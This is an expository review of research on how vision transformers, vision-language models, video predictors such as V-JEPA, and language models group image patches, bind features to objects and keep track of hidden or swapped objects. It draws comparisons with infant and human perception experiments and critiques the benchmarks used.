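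The contents of a slot depend on what helps with the task, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. For reconstructing a picture, a patch of even colour may be as useful a unit as a cup. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing slot models are too sensitive to low-level features and limited in how well they capture contours and shapes. Researchers therefore still have to test whether a slot represents an object.

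### Do ordinary vision transformers bind without slots?

Most large vision models have no slots. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such models learn on their own which parts of an image go together. The test is whether a probe can predict, from the activations of two image patches, whether both lie on the same object.

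They compared several probes, each suited to a different way of storing the answer.

- The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores.
- The quadratic probe multiplies activations of one patch by activations of the other, in learned combinations.
- The diagonal probe also multiplies, but only matches each activation with its counterpart in the other patch.
- The class and identity probes first assign each patch to a kind of thing, or to a particular object, and then compare the assignments.

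A simple case shows why multiplying might be necessary. Suppose an activation is +1 on every patch of one deer and −1 on every patch of another. The product of two patches' activations is +1 if they belong to the same deer and −1 if they belong to different deer. The sum is +2 or −2 for the same deer and 0 for different deer, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the two cases.

Li and colleagues used photographs of everyday scenes in which people had outlined the objects. On activations from DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision transformer, the quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward and reached 90.2%, while the linear probe did much worse. The full quadratic probe beat the diagonal one, which suggests that the information is spread across many combinations of activations. It also beat the class probe, so the activations contain information beyond the kind of object each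 patch belongs to.

Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. A single cut-off on the distance between the two patches' embeddings scored 77.16%. The models differed considerably, as their best layers show:

| Model | What its training rewards | Accuracy | Points above always "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Similar outputs for different views of one image | 90.2% | 17.6 |
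| Supervised on ImageNet | Naming the main object | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 3.7 |

Three other sizes of DINOv2 scored between 86.7% and 88.8%. All four models in the table are large vision transformers, so Li and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from certain kinds of training and not from the architecture. They plausibly explain DINOv2's result by noting that two views of one image often show the same objects, so training rewards extracting what stays the same about them. But the models also differ in their training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective.

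### Two identical cars

For a harder test, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red patches from a car and the boat. In the middle layers, it mostly grouped the patches of each vehicle. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, by the final layer the probe classified many pairs of patches from the two cars as belonging to the same object with high confidence.

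An experimenter who probes only the last layer could therefore conclude that the model can't distinguish the cars, even though its middle layers do.

The model seems to distinguish the cars by their positions. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches look identical and have the same position code, attention gives them identical outputs. So only position can distinguish corresponding patches of two identical cars. They also find that a patch's position becomes harder to decode late in the network, at about the stage where the cars merge. These results fit Clark's view that the senses assign features to places better than they fit a view on which each car has its own state wherever it is.

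Another experiment by Li and colleagues can be explained the same way. They placed four copies of a car in one image, each cut into patches the same way, and subtracted the activations of one copy's patches from those of the matching patches in each other copy. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each other car. They interpret this as evidence that patches of one object share a "binding vector". But every patch of the second car is also displaced from its counterpart in the first by the same distance and direction, so the clusters could reflect only that displacement.

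### What happens when the signal is disturbed

To see whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used their probe to isolate the relevant part of each patch's activations at layer 18, then shuffled these parts among the patches. They retrained simple readouts to divide the images into regions and measured how well those regions overlapped with the true ones. Overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for kinds of thing. When they instead used the true outlines to give every patch of an object that object's average signal, overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

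They also measured part of the loss that DINOv2 was trained to reduce, and shuffling raised it from 0.618 to 0.675. This is better evidence than the overlap scores that DINOv2 uses information about which patches go together. The overlap scores came from readouts that the experimenters trained to outline objects, and it is unsurprising that these do worse without that information.

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that the signal "actively guides attention". Their evidence is a correlation between the signal in one layer and attention in the next, which they call modest (0.16 in one case and 0.20 in another). They also say that they do not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on downstream tasks, and that they assume the probe cleanly separates binding from other features. They are right to be cautious, because shuffling could also disturb information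 about position or texture. As with the lawnmower, a random control would help. It would shuffle an equally large part of the activations, chosen at random.

### Why 90% may mean little

Accuracy can be very misleading when the numbers of "same" and "different" pairs are unequal. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 pairs of patches, 200 on the same object and 800 on different objects. In 100 of the 800 "different" pairs, the two objects belong to the same class, such as two cups. The table shows the scores of three rules that use no knowledge of objects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "same" pairs and the accuracy on "different" pairs.

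| Rule (invented figures) | Right on same object (of 200) | Right on different classes (of 700) | Right on two of a class (of 100) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "different" | 0 | 700 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| "Same" if the class matches | 200 | 700 | 0 | 90% | 94% |
| "Same" if the patches are close | 150 | 640 | 80 | 87% | 83% |

The first rule scores poorly on balanced accuracy, but the second scores very well. The second rule can't distinguish one cup from another, and this failure shows up only on pairs from two objects of the same class. The third rule does fairly well even on those pairs, because two cups usually stand some distance apart. It fails on the far ends of a long sofa and on two cups that touch.

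A good test would therefore use equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, draw the "different" pairs from two objects of one class, and match the distances across the two kinds of pairs. If the model can still tell "same" pairs from "different" ones, neither class nor distance can explain why.

### Objects or local coherence?

Singal's October 2026 preprint, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, applies several of these controls. It is the work of one independent researcher and hasn't been peer reviewed, so its figures need confirmation. Singal trained probes on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, using equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, and examined how the results depended on the distance between the patches.

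The probability that the probe groups two patches of one object falls as they get farther apart. Singal fits the curve

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it flattens out. For the largest objects, at an early layer of DINOv3, the probability was 0.74 for patches less than three apart and 0.50 for patches more than 22 apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar, which points to distance rather than size as the cause. The decline also appeared with three kinds of probe, on a second set of photographs and in CLIP. In MAE there was almost no signal to decline. The rate was less stable than the decline itself, so Singal doesn't put weight on any exact value of λ.

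This explains why accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more, a drop that a single accuracy figure would not show. Large objects contain many pairs of distant patches, which small objects lack.

The probe also confused two objects of the same class more often than two objects of different classes, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap stayed at about 13 points when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A simple measure of activation similarity showed a gap of only 5 or 6 points, so similarity doesn't explain all of the probe's gap. The result agrees with what happened to the identical cars in DINOv2's later layers.

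Singal also found that the probe groups a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it groups two patches of the mug. This is hard to interpret because a handle has its own shape but is also part of the mug. Training the probe on outlines of whole objects may have taught it to group the handle with the mug. If so, the result reflects the labels more than the network.

The decline with distance alone doesn't show whether the signal marks objects or only locally coherent stretches of image. It is harder to tell that the two ends of a train belong together than that two neighbouring patches do, so a fallible signal for objects might also weaken with distance. Singal concedes that some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, and relies more on the level c, arguing that distant patches of one object stay grouped more often than proximity can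 explain. According to Singal, c is far above chance at some layers, but on the second set of photographs it was about 0.43 for DINOv3. How well that figure supports the argument depends on how often the probe also groups distant patches of different objects.

Some evidence suggests that the probe detects more than local coherence. In one of Li and colleagues' images, it distinguished overlapping deer and grouped separated regions of the same deer, which would be difficult using local coherence alone. But Li and colleagues' images are selected examples, while Singal's figures are averages over many images.

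The signal is best described as grouping nearby patches that are likely to belong together and, to some extent, things of the same class. This is close to the condition McLear attributes to animals, which pick out particulars by continuity and cohesion. The signal is more than a detector for red, but it does not represent two cups as separate objects, each with its own features. The tests with two objects of one class count against calling it "object identity".

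### From grouped patches to bound features

Knowing which patches go together doesn't settle which features go together. Huang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the patch experiments, tested this directly with their measure of binding information. They made images that each contained 18 coloured shapes and trained probes to recover which combinations of colour and shape were present. There were 39.9 bits of uncertainty to remove.

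The best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%, from the summary token of DINOv2-Large. A linear probe recovered 14.3%, almost all of which the list of colours and shapes already implied. A probe that could weight the patches recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%, from the full set of patch tokens. When a particular combination was in the image, the patch with the highest weight was almost always on the object with that combination.

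So a developer who uses only the summary token discards about half the information about which features belong together. The patches retain nearly all of it, at least for solid shapes that don't overlap. With such pictures, a model can pass the test just by assigning features to locations.

Overlap makes the task harder. When Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in rendered scenes so that objects hid more of each other, the share of binding information that went beyond the features fell from 58.7% to 45.0% for a summary of the whole image. But Singal found that hiding part of an object did not affect the grouping of its patches once size was controlled. These results are compatible because a network may group the visible patches of a half-hidden cup correctly and still fail to preserve the cup's colour when it compresses the scene.

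### Binding errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so their binding errors are easy to observe. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* distinguishes reporting an object that isn't in the image from giving the wrong attribute to one that is, and notes that most earlier benchmarks tested only for the first kind of error. A model could score well on those benchmarks and still swap the colours of two cups.

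Researchers were already testing models for such errors in 2022. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) argued that the binding problem causes all of these models' difficulties with scenes of several objects. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that a model's descriptions became steadily less accurate as more groups of three objects in the scene shared features. In another experiment from 2024, a model shown a grid of patterns described one block as "a triangle with an X inside", combining elements of two neighbouring blocks. Giving the model each block as a separate image greatly reduced such errors.

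The 2024 paper attributes the errors to how the models encode combinations of features. A conjunctive code has a separate pattern for every combination, so the patterns for a red square and a red circle have nothing in common. A compositional code uses the same pattern for red in both. This reuse lets a model handle new combinations, but it also lets the red of one object interfere with another. The paper infers from the errors that the models use compositional codes.

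Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this inference on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They showed it single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, each at 81 positions, and compared the activations. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with that expected from a conjunctive one. When the model then searched for a target among other letters, it attended mainly to letters that shared a feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute binding errors to this interference. But the attention pattern alone might only reflect a sensible search strategy, since checking the green letters first is a good way to find a green T.

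Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained one copy of the model to answer directly and another to "point" first, by writing out the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn, much as people attend to one letter after another. Both copies learned to find a single target among 50 letters almost perfectly. When the experimenters added more targets, which should make finding one easier, only the pointing copy stayed accurate. For counting, the training images contained at most ten objects. On images with 11 to 15, the pointing copy did well, while the direct copy's accuracy fell to 0%. The direct copy had evidently learned regularities of the training images instead of how to search or count.

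Haputhanthri and colleagues' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors holds for their artificial tasks. With photographs of real scenes, both copies struggled even with the numbers of objects they had trained on, though pointing still helped. The method also needs worked examples of pointing for each task, which the researchers don't expect to be practical for tasks in general. They trained open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for the largest models now in use.

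Together with the probing results, these experiments suggest that the main difficulty is often using the information about which features belong to which object. Vision-language models generally receive all the patch tokens, from which a probe could recover nearly all the bindings in simple scenes. Yet a model can still answer wrongly about such scenes unless something makes it process one object at a time.

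### Does pointing pick out an object?

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models use spatial indices to bind features. An index picks out an object by its location, whatever its colour or shape, as the phrase "the thing over there" does. It resembles the binding IDs found in language models. The paper traces binding errors to failures of these indices. If this is right, the models have a way to tell apart two identical cups in one image by their locations.

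Counting shows how such a system treats several objects of the same kind. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo, a model already trained to point, while it counted objects in photographs. When they replaced its attention at one step with its attention at a later step, Molmo wrote the later object's coordinates and went on to the object after that, skipping those in between. When they instead made Molmo attend again to an object it had already counted, it continued with the next object it hadn't reached rather than starting over from the earlier one.

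Altering these attention states changes the output in a specific and predictable way, which is good evidence that the model uses them. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that Molmo keeps a record of the objects it has counted, but a simpler mechanism would also explain the results. If the model goes through the image in a fixed order and stores only the farthest place it has reached, it will count each of five cups once without storing anything about any particular cup.

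Pictures in which two objects share the same location would help to decide between these explanations. For example, a photographer could put a cup behind a larger glass bowl so that their centres line up in the picture. A model that relied only on the coordinates of those centres could then count one object instead of two, or attribute a chip in the cup to the bowl.

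## Testing whether an object is treated as the same across views and time

A model that counts five cups in a photograph only has to tell them apart while all five are in view. To treat a cup as one lasting object, it must also connect its current input with earlier input, from another angle or from before a screen hid the cup. Psychologists studied this ability in people first, and researchers have borrowed many of their tests for networks.

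### How people follow a thing

Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an "object file" for each thing it follows and stores the thing's features there. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes a typical experiment. Two shapes each contain a letter. The shapes then trade places, and a single letter appears in one of them. People identify the letter faster if it appears in the shape that contained it before, even though that shape has moved. The file can also stay open while its contents change, as when a film crowd shouts "It's a bird; it's a plane; it's Superman!" and "it" refers to the same thing throughout.

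Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a simpler mechanism, the visual index, which points to an object like a finger resting on it and stores none of its features. The standard test for this kind of ability is multiple-object tracking. Several identical dots appear, a few flash, and then they all move. The viewer has to pick out the ones that flashed, and can't use colour or shape to do it because the dots are identical. People can follow about three or four dots, or up to eight if the dots move slowly, and they do about as well when the dots pass completely behind other things.

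In 2000, Blaser, Pylyshyn and Holcombe removed the other cue, location, by showing viewers the two overlapping striped patches mentioned earlier. Viewers could still follow one of them, so people need neither fixed features nor separate locations to track an object. They may still need some kind of continuity, since each patch changed gradually and a viewer could follow its changes in colour and orientation much as she would follow movement through space.

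People may see one object even when something goes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing. This "tunnel effect" is more likely if the two appearances are similar. People also remember a hidden object's position and direction of motion better than its colour and shape. So a network may have tracked a hidden cup even if it no longer represents the cup's colour.

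### What infants expect, and whether features can explain it

Infants can't report what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches a possible event and a matching impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer surprise. Peters and Kriegeskorte conclude that some basic form of object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, may be innate or develop within three or four months of birth.

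Fei Xu and Susan Carey used two screens with a gap between them. A yellow duck appears from behind one screen and goes back, and then an identical duck does the same at the other screen. Infants show surprise if the screens rise and reveal only one duck. The usual explanation is that the infants worked out that there were two ducks, because a single duck would have had to cross the gap and they saw none cross.

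*Why Not Just Features?* (2020) offers a rival explanation, that infants learn which patterns of features tend to follow which others and don't represent individual ducks. Two screens with a gap between them have more edges than one screen, and an infant could use such a difference to predict a pattern with two ducks. The paper examines six types of experiment that Stavans and colleagues had explained with two systems, one that keeps object files and one that predicts physical events from features. It argues that the second system alone accounts for the results of five of the six.

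In the sixth, a small blue ball and a bigger red ball come out from behind a screen one after the other, and infants aren't surprised to find only one ball there afterwards. Stavans and colleagues say the infant has no expectation because the two systems give different numbers of balls. On the feature account, the infant has no combined pattern to expect because she has never seen the two balls' features together.

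The rival account is hard to refute because changing the number of visible things always changes something about what is visible. An experimenter could keep both screens and vary only whether a duck crosses the gap, but a duck in the gap is a visible feature too. Proponents of the account need to specify which regularities infants have learned, so that experimenters can test whether infants' expectations carry over to arrangements those regularities don't cover. The same doubt applies to neural networks, which the paper uses to illustrate that a system can predict the next frame of a video without representing any individual thing. With networks, though, an experimenter can examine the training data and change the activations.

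### Invariance and constancy

An internal state is invariant if it stays the same when the view changes. Constancy requires more. For example, the angle s that a cup fills in the image is roughly its width S divided by its distance d. A system can be invariant to size by discarding s, but to have size constancy it must recover S, which it can do by multiplying s by an estimate of d.

| Scene | Image size, in radians | State that tracks image size | Invariant "cup" state | Size-constant state |
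|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 8 cm wide, 1 m away | 0.08 | 0.08 | cup | 8 cm |
| The same cup, 2 m away | 0.04 | 0.04 | cup | 8 cm |
| Cup 16 cm wide, 2 m away | 0.08 | 0.08 | cup | 16 cm |

The third scene distinguishes the invariant state from the size-constant one, because only the size-constant state differs for a bigger cup. The first two scenes can't distinguish them, because both states stay the same as the cup recedes.

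Burge's criterion requires the pattern in the last column, where the state stays the same across different images of one size and differs between sizes that produce the same image. Kant's contrast between the ship and the house requires the system to keep a separate record of the view, which Burge's criterion does not, because a viewer can't separate changes in her views from changes in the thing unless she has some information about both. A robot that reaches for a cup also needs both, because it has to set how wide to open its hand and how far to extend its arm.

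Tests of image models have mostly measured invariance. An early example is *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), which trained a standard image network to detect whether a picture contained a closed outline. The network was right on 99.95% of new pictures of the same type, while people scored about 88%. It also handled curved outlines and outlines with more sides. But it did little better than chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, which doesn't affect whether an outline is closed. A second network, which could combine evidence only from squares of 33 by 33 pixels, still reached almost 90%, relying largely on short loose ends that appeared only in the open figures. The first network seems to have used some other cue.

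Funke and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that networks could classify photographs well by texture or by shape. Training on pictures repainted in other styles made the networks more robust to some distortions. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) called deep neural networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognize objects. They noted that these comparisons of networks with people cover only naming an object's kind. People can also pick out their own cat from a dozen others, which is closer to treating an object as the same one.

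Accuracy is no longer the main problem. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested hundreds of image networks and found that 111 classified photographs about as accurately as people and four did better. But the most accurate networks relied on parts of the picture that people consider unimportant, such as background textures and watermarks. If a network classifies a kayak by the water around it, rotating the kayak won't change its answer, so a test with unusual poses must change the background too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues as evidence that constancy is still unreliable in models that answer in words.

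### Possible and impossible videos

Video models allow a more direct test, because some of them learn by predicting parts of a video that trainers have hidden. Meta's V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into activations, and a predictor, which uses the activations for the visible parts to predict the activations, rather than the pixels, for the hidden parts.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used this to copy the infant experiments. They gave V-JEPA the first frames of a video, had it predict the activations for later frames, and compared these with the encoder's activations for what actually happened. If ẑ is the prediction and z the outcome, each a list of n numbers, then

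surprise = (1/n) Σ |ẑₖ − zₖ|.

The model passes the test for a pair of videos if its "surprise", meaning only its prediction error, is higher for the impossible one. The model "expects" an outcome only in the sense that its error would be smaller if that outcome happened.

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50%, and untrained copies scored close to that. A smaller version scored 85.7% on object permanence in IntPhys, against 51.4% for untrained copies, but did not significantly outperform them on colour constancy in GRASP. Perhaps its activations carried too little information about colour, in which case the result may not be comparable to the human tolerance for colour changes in the tunnel effect. For each model and type of event, Garrido and colleagues used the number of opening frames that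 gave the best score, so the figures are best cases.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its videos are grouped in fours to block shortcuts. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either turns aside or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the obstacle and normal without it, so neither the obstacle nor the ball's path is enough on its own to tell whether a video is possible.

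| Accuracy | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B, another video predictor | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering in words | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set figures are each model's best from several runs, which makes the gap to human performance more striking. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. The first column shows that a model can do very well on simple scenes with hidden objects but lack an ability that transfers to realistic scenes.

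### Where the surprise falls

A single surprise score for a whole video can also be right for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured the error only there. They compared this local measure with the whole-video score on 150 pairs, using an early checkpoint of a small V-JEPA they were training on video from cameras worn by young children. Both measures were right on 47 pairs, only the local one on 24, only the whole-video one on 19, and neither on 60. The two measures therefore disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). The model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure, so these results are evidence about the measures, not about the model's ability.

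The difference also matters for fully trained models. A V-JEPA trained on another set of children's recordings scored about 80% on continuity over the whole video but only 54% where the violation happened. A much larger V-JEPA scored about 68% over the whole video and 73% where the violation happened. Xu and Cai also found cases in which the error at the critical place was higher for the possible event. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a moving ball may be harder to predict than the empty background left by a ball that has vanished. If so, a model could fail this test because the ball is hard to predict, regardless of what the model retains about it.

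### What remains of a hidden ball

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 without using total surprise. They rendered a ball moving along a row, hid the strip ahead of it from the model, and had the predictor fill in the missing activations. They then compared the prediction with the encoder's activations for two complete videos, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished. As a control, they ran the same test on scenes in which no ball ever appeared. The table gives the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the video with the ball, for the middle-sized of three models.

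| Seconds hidden | Moving ball | Control | Stationary ball | Control | Copy of last view, stationary ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 30% | 100% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 0% | 83% | 23% | 80% |
| 0.53 | 18% | 2% | 63% | 7% | 98% |
| 1.07 | 3% | 0% | 52% | 0% | 98% |
| 2.93 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2% | 100% |

By this measure, the model loses track of a moving ball almost immediately and a stationary one more slowly. The last column shows what a system would score if it copied the activations from the last visible frame. From half a second on, the model scores worse than this baseline even on the stationary ball.

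The encoder's activations still contain the information. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a linear probe could read from the box's activations whether the ball was inside, with 91–100% accuracy for three and a half seconds. In matched scenes where the box later opened, the encoder's probe found the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of cases after half a second and in none after that. So the predictor hardly uses this information from the encoder. The encoder also processes all the frames of a clip together, so the box's activations can draw directly on earlier frames in which the ball was visible, which is different from carrying a memory forward.

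Some trace of the hidden ball remains in the prediction, so "loses" is a little too strong. On a scale where 0 is the video without the ball and 1 is the video with it, the prediction for a moving ball was at 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. But the trace is usually too weak to bring the prediction closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it. Xie and Alanwar also hid the ball differently from the way V-JEPA 2 was trained, with about 90% of the picture hidden. When they hid that much, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes still lost it within about 0.3 seconds. All these results come from simple rendered scenes, so real footage might give different ones.

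Training can change the outcome quickly. After 3,000 training steps on rendered scenes with containers, the predictor predicted a ball in a closed box in every test scene, and in 85–97% of scenes with real video as the background. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without the container task raised the score to about 94%, and training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to about 89%. Those last scenes could not teach a model that objects persist along a path, so about half the gain seems to come from adapting to rendered images. The container-trained predictor also acquired a strong bias toward predicting that hidden balls remain, and it kept predicting one for over a second in a test where the final frames showed that the ball was gone.

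These failures count against the model on Strawson's standard, but matter less on Burge's standard for bodies, which covers only things in view.

### Telling an object tracker from a feature tracker

Suppose two identical white cups stand on a turntable, and the left one has a red sticker on its base. The experimenter tips up both cups to show their bases, then puts them down. She lowers a screen that hides the cups but not the turntable's rim, and turns the table halfway round. A mark on the rim shows viewers how far it has turned. Without such a clue, nobody could know that the cups had changed places. When the screen rises, the cups look just as they did before, and she tips up the one on the right.

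Two more tests use the same cups. In one, the cup with the sticker slides into a short tunnel, and a blue cup comes out when and where the first cup should. In the other, a hand reaches behind the screen and takes away the cup with the sticker, which is in full view once it clears the screen. The table compares a system that stores only which features the scene contains, a system that stores features at the places where it last registered them, and a system that keeps a state for each cup.

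| Event | Features in the scene | Features at their last places | A state for each cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-turn, right cup tipped up | A sticker under either cup | No sticker | A sticker |
| White cup goes in, blue cup comes out | A white cup somewhere | A white cup in the tunnel | An empty tunnel, and a sticker under the blue cup |
| Hand takes the cup with the sticker | A cup and a sticker | Two cups, with a sticker under the left one | One cup, with no sticker |

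The tunnel prediction assumes that the third system links the two appearances by their path, as people often do. If the system treated the blue cup as a new object, it would predict that the white cup was still in the tunnel. It would still be tracking objects, but with a stricter rule for when two appearances belong to the same object.

The three systems differ in what they predict after the blue cup comes out. High surprise at the blue cup itself doesn't separate them, because all three could have predicted white. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a smaller model that also predicts activations, includes tests in which an object abruptly changes colour or jumps to a random place. The model's surprise consistently rose at the jumps. These tests are a sensible check on whether the model has learned how scenes usually change, but a system that only stores features at places would also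 react to the jumps.

For the turntable, the experimenter can calculate D, the model's error at the base of the right-hand cup when there is no sticker minus its error when there is one. Stickers may be harder to predict than bare bases, so she also runs trials with a full turn, which brings each cup back to where it started. Suppose D is 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06 after a half-turn and 0.42 − 0.52 = −0.10 after a full turn. The difference of 0.16 means the half-turn shifted the model's expectation towards a sticker on the right. For either of the first two systems, the difference would be about zero.

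A positive result can still come from a shortcut. The network may have learned to flip the whole picture after a half-turn, without a separate state for each cup. To check, the experimenter can put one cup on a fixed stand and let the turntable move only the other. Painting the cups different colours would let a network succeed by remembering which colour went with the sticker. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for video generators has the same weakness as a test of tracking by path. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, change places and reopen. A generator can get this right by linking each object to the mark on its box. The benchmark's main results are ratings based on people's preferences between generated videos. These ratings rank the models but don't show how often each one puts the right object in the right box.

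Some networks behave like the simpler systems in the table. Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on real video, using masks that hid part of the picture from some moment until the end of the clip. The trained predictor retained information about a moving ball for about a second after it was hidden, but usually as if the ball had stopped where it was last visible, as a system that stores features at places would.

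They also tested Cosmos with a ball inside a moving box. Compared with scenes that had never contained a ball, Cosmos seemed to retain information about this one. But it gave the ball no more weight than in scenes where a ball had rolled out of the picture as the box closed, so it apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene rather than specifically in the box. When the box stayed still, Cosmos passed both comparisons.

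The removal test revealed another shortcut. Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on clips of real hands that closed over a coin and reopened. It predicted a coin in 75% of test clips in which the hand had closed over one, but also in every clip in which someone had removed the coin before the hand closed. It had learned to predict a coin whenever the hand had held one earlier. After they also trained the encoder and added clips in which the coin was removed, the model was right on all eight held-out clips from one dataset and predicted no coin in any of the clips where someone had removed it.

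## Testing how language models keep track of the things a text mentions

A few sentences of text can pose the same problem as the coin in the hand. Suppose a language model reads that Box A contains a key and Box B contains a ring, and is then asked what Box A contains. The model has to match each object with its box, because the text would contain the same words if the key and ring were switched. Now suppose the text adds "Swap the contents of the two boxes" before the question. The only sentence that mentions Box A together with an object is now out of date. A person could revise her picture of the boxes as soon as she reads about the swap, or she could remember the sentences and work out the answer when asked.

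Researchers make up the facts in such texts, so the model can't have learned them in training. The information it uses to match the key with its box must be in its activations for that text.

### What a binding ID is

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a matching sentence about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They call the people entities and the countries attributes. They propose that the model answers in four steps.

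1. It assigns one binding ID to the pair Alice and France, and another to the pair Bob and Thailand.
2. It adds a vector for the first ID to the activations at "Alice", and a vector for the second ID to those at "Bob".
3. It does the same at "France" and "Thailand", using a corresponding set of vectors for attributes.
4. When the question names Bob, it finds the attribute whose ID matches Bob's, which is Thailand, and answers "Bangkok".

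In symbols, the activations at the k-th entity e and the k-th attribute a are

Z(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Z(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where f is the part that depends on the person or country and b is the ID. Since b depends only on k, Alice would have the same ID as anyone else who appeared in the first pair.

Nobody can read b directly from a single activation, because the activation is the sum of the two parts. Feng and Steinhardt therefore averaged the activations at each of the two country positions over 500 samples and subtracted the first average from the second. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two IDs. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the IDs without changing the countries. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b then gave the correct answer for the original text.

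| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

After the change, the model almost always gave each person the other's city. If the change had only damaged the activations, the model would have been right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the correct answers, as expected, because each person's ID again matched the right country's.

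A larger model, LLaMA-65b, also used the exchanged pairings in its reasoning. In a harder task, the question added facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked for one person's favourite colour. Exchanging either set of IDs alone lowered the model's accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71–77%. The ID is therefore better evidence of representation than the Golden Gate Bridge pattern was, because changing it changes the model's answers about a person as one would predict.

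The same vectors work in different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt removed the IDs from texts about three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance, one in three. Adding IDs from texts about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, and adding IDs from texts about food raised it to 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs. IDs from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, so the mechanism doesn't require a name and its country to be side by side.

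Models don't always bind this way. In a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13b stored each option together with its letter at the option's tokens, without an ID linking them.

### Order of mention and lookbacks

Feng and Steinhardt's k counts pairs, and later researchers have interpreted it more literally as an order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, re-examined binding IDs using texts about boxes and their contents. According to the summary in Steele, Wen and Han's *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Dai and colleagues found a small set of directions in the activations that encodes the order of entities and attributes, which they called an ordering ID. Changing the activations along these directions reassigned the attributes.

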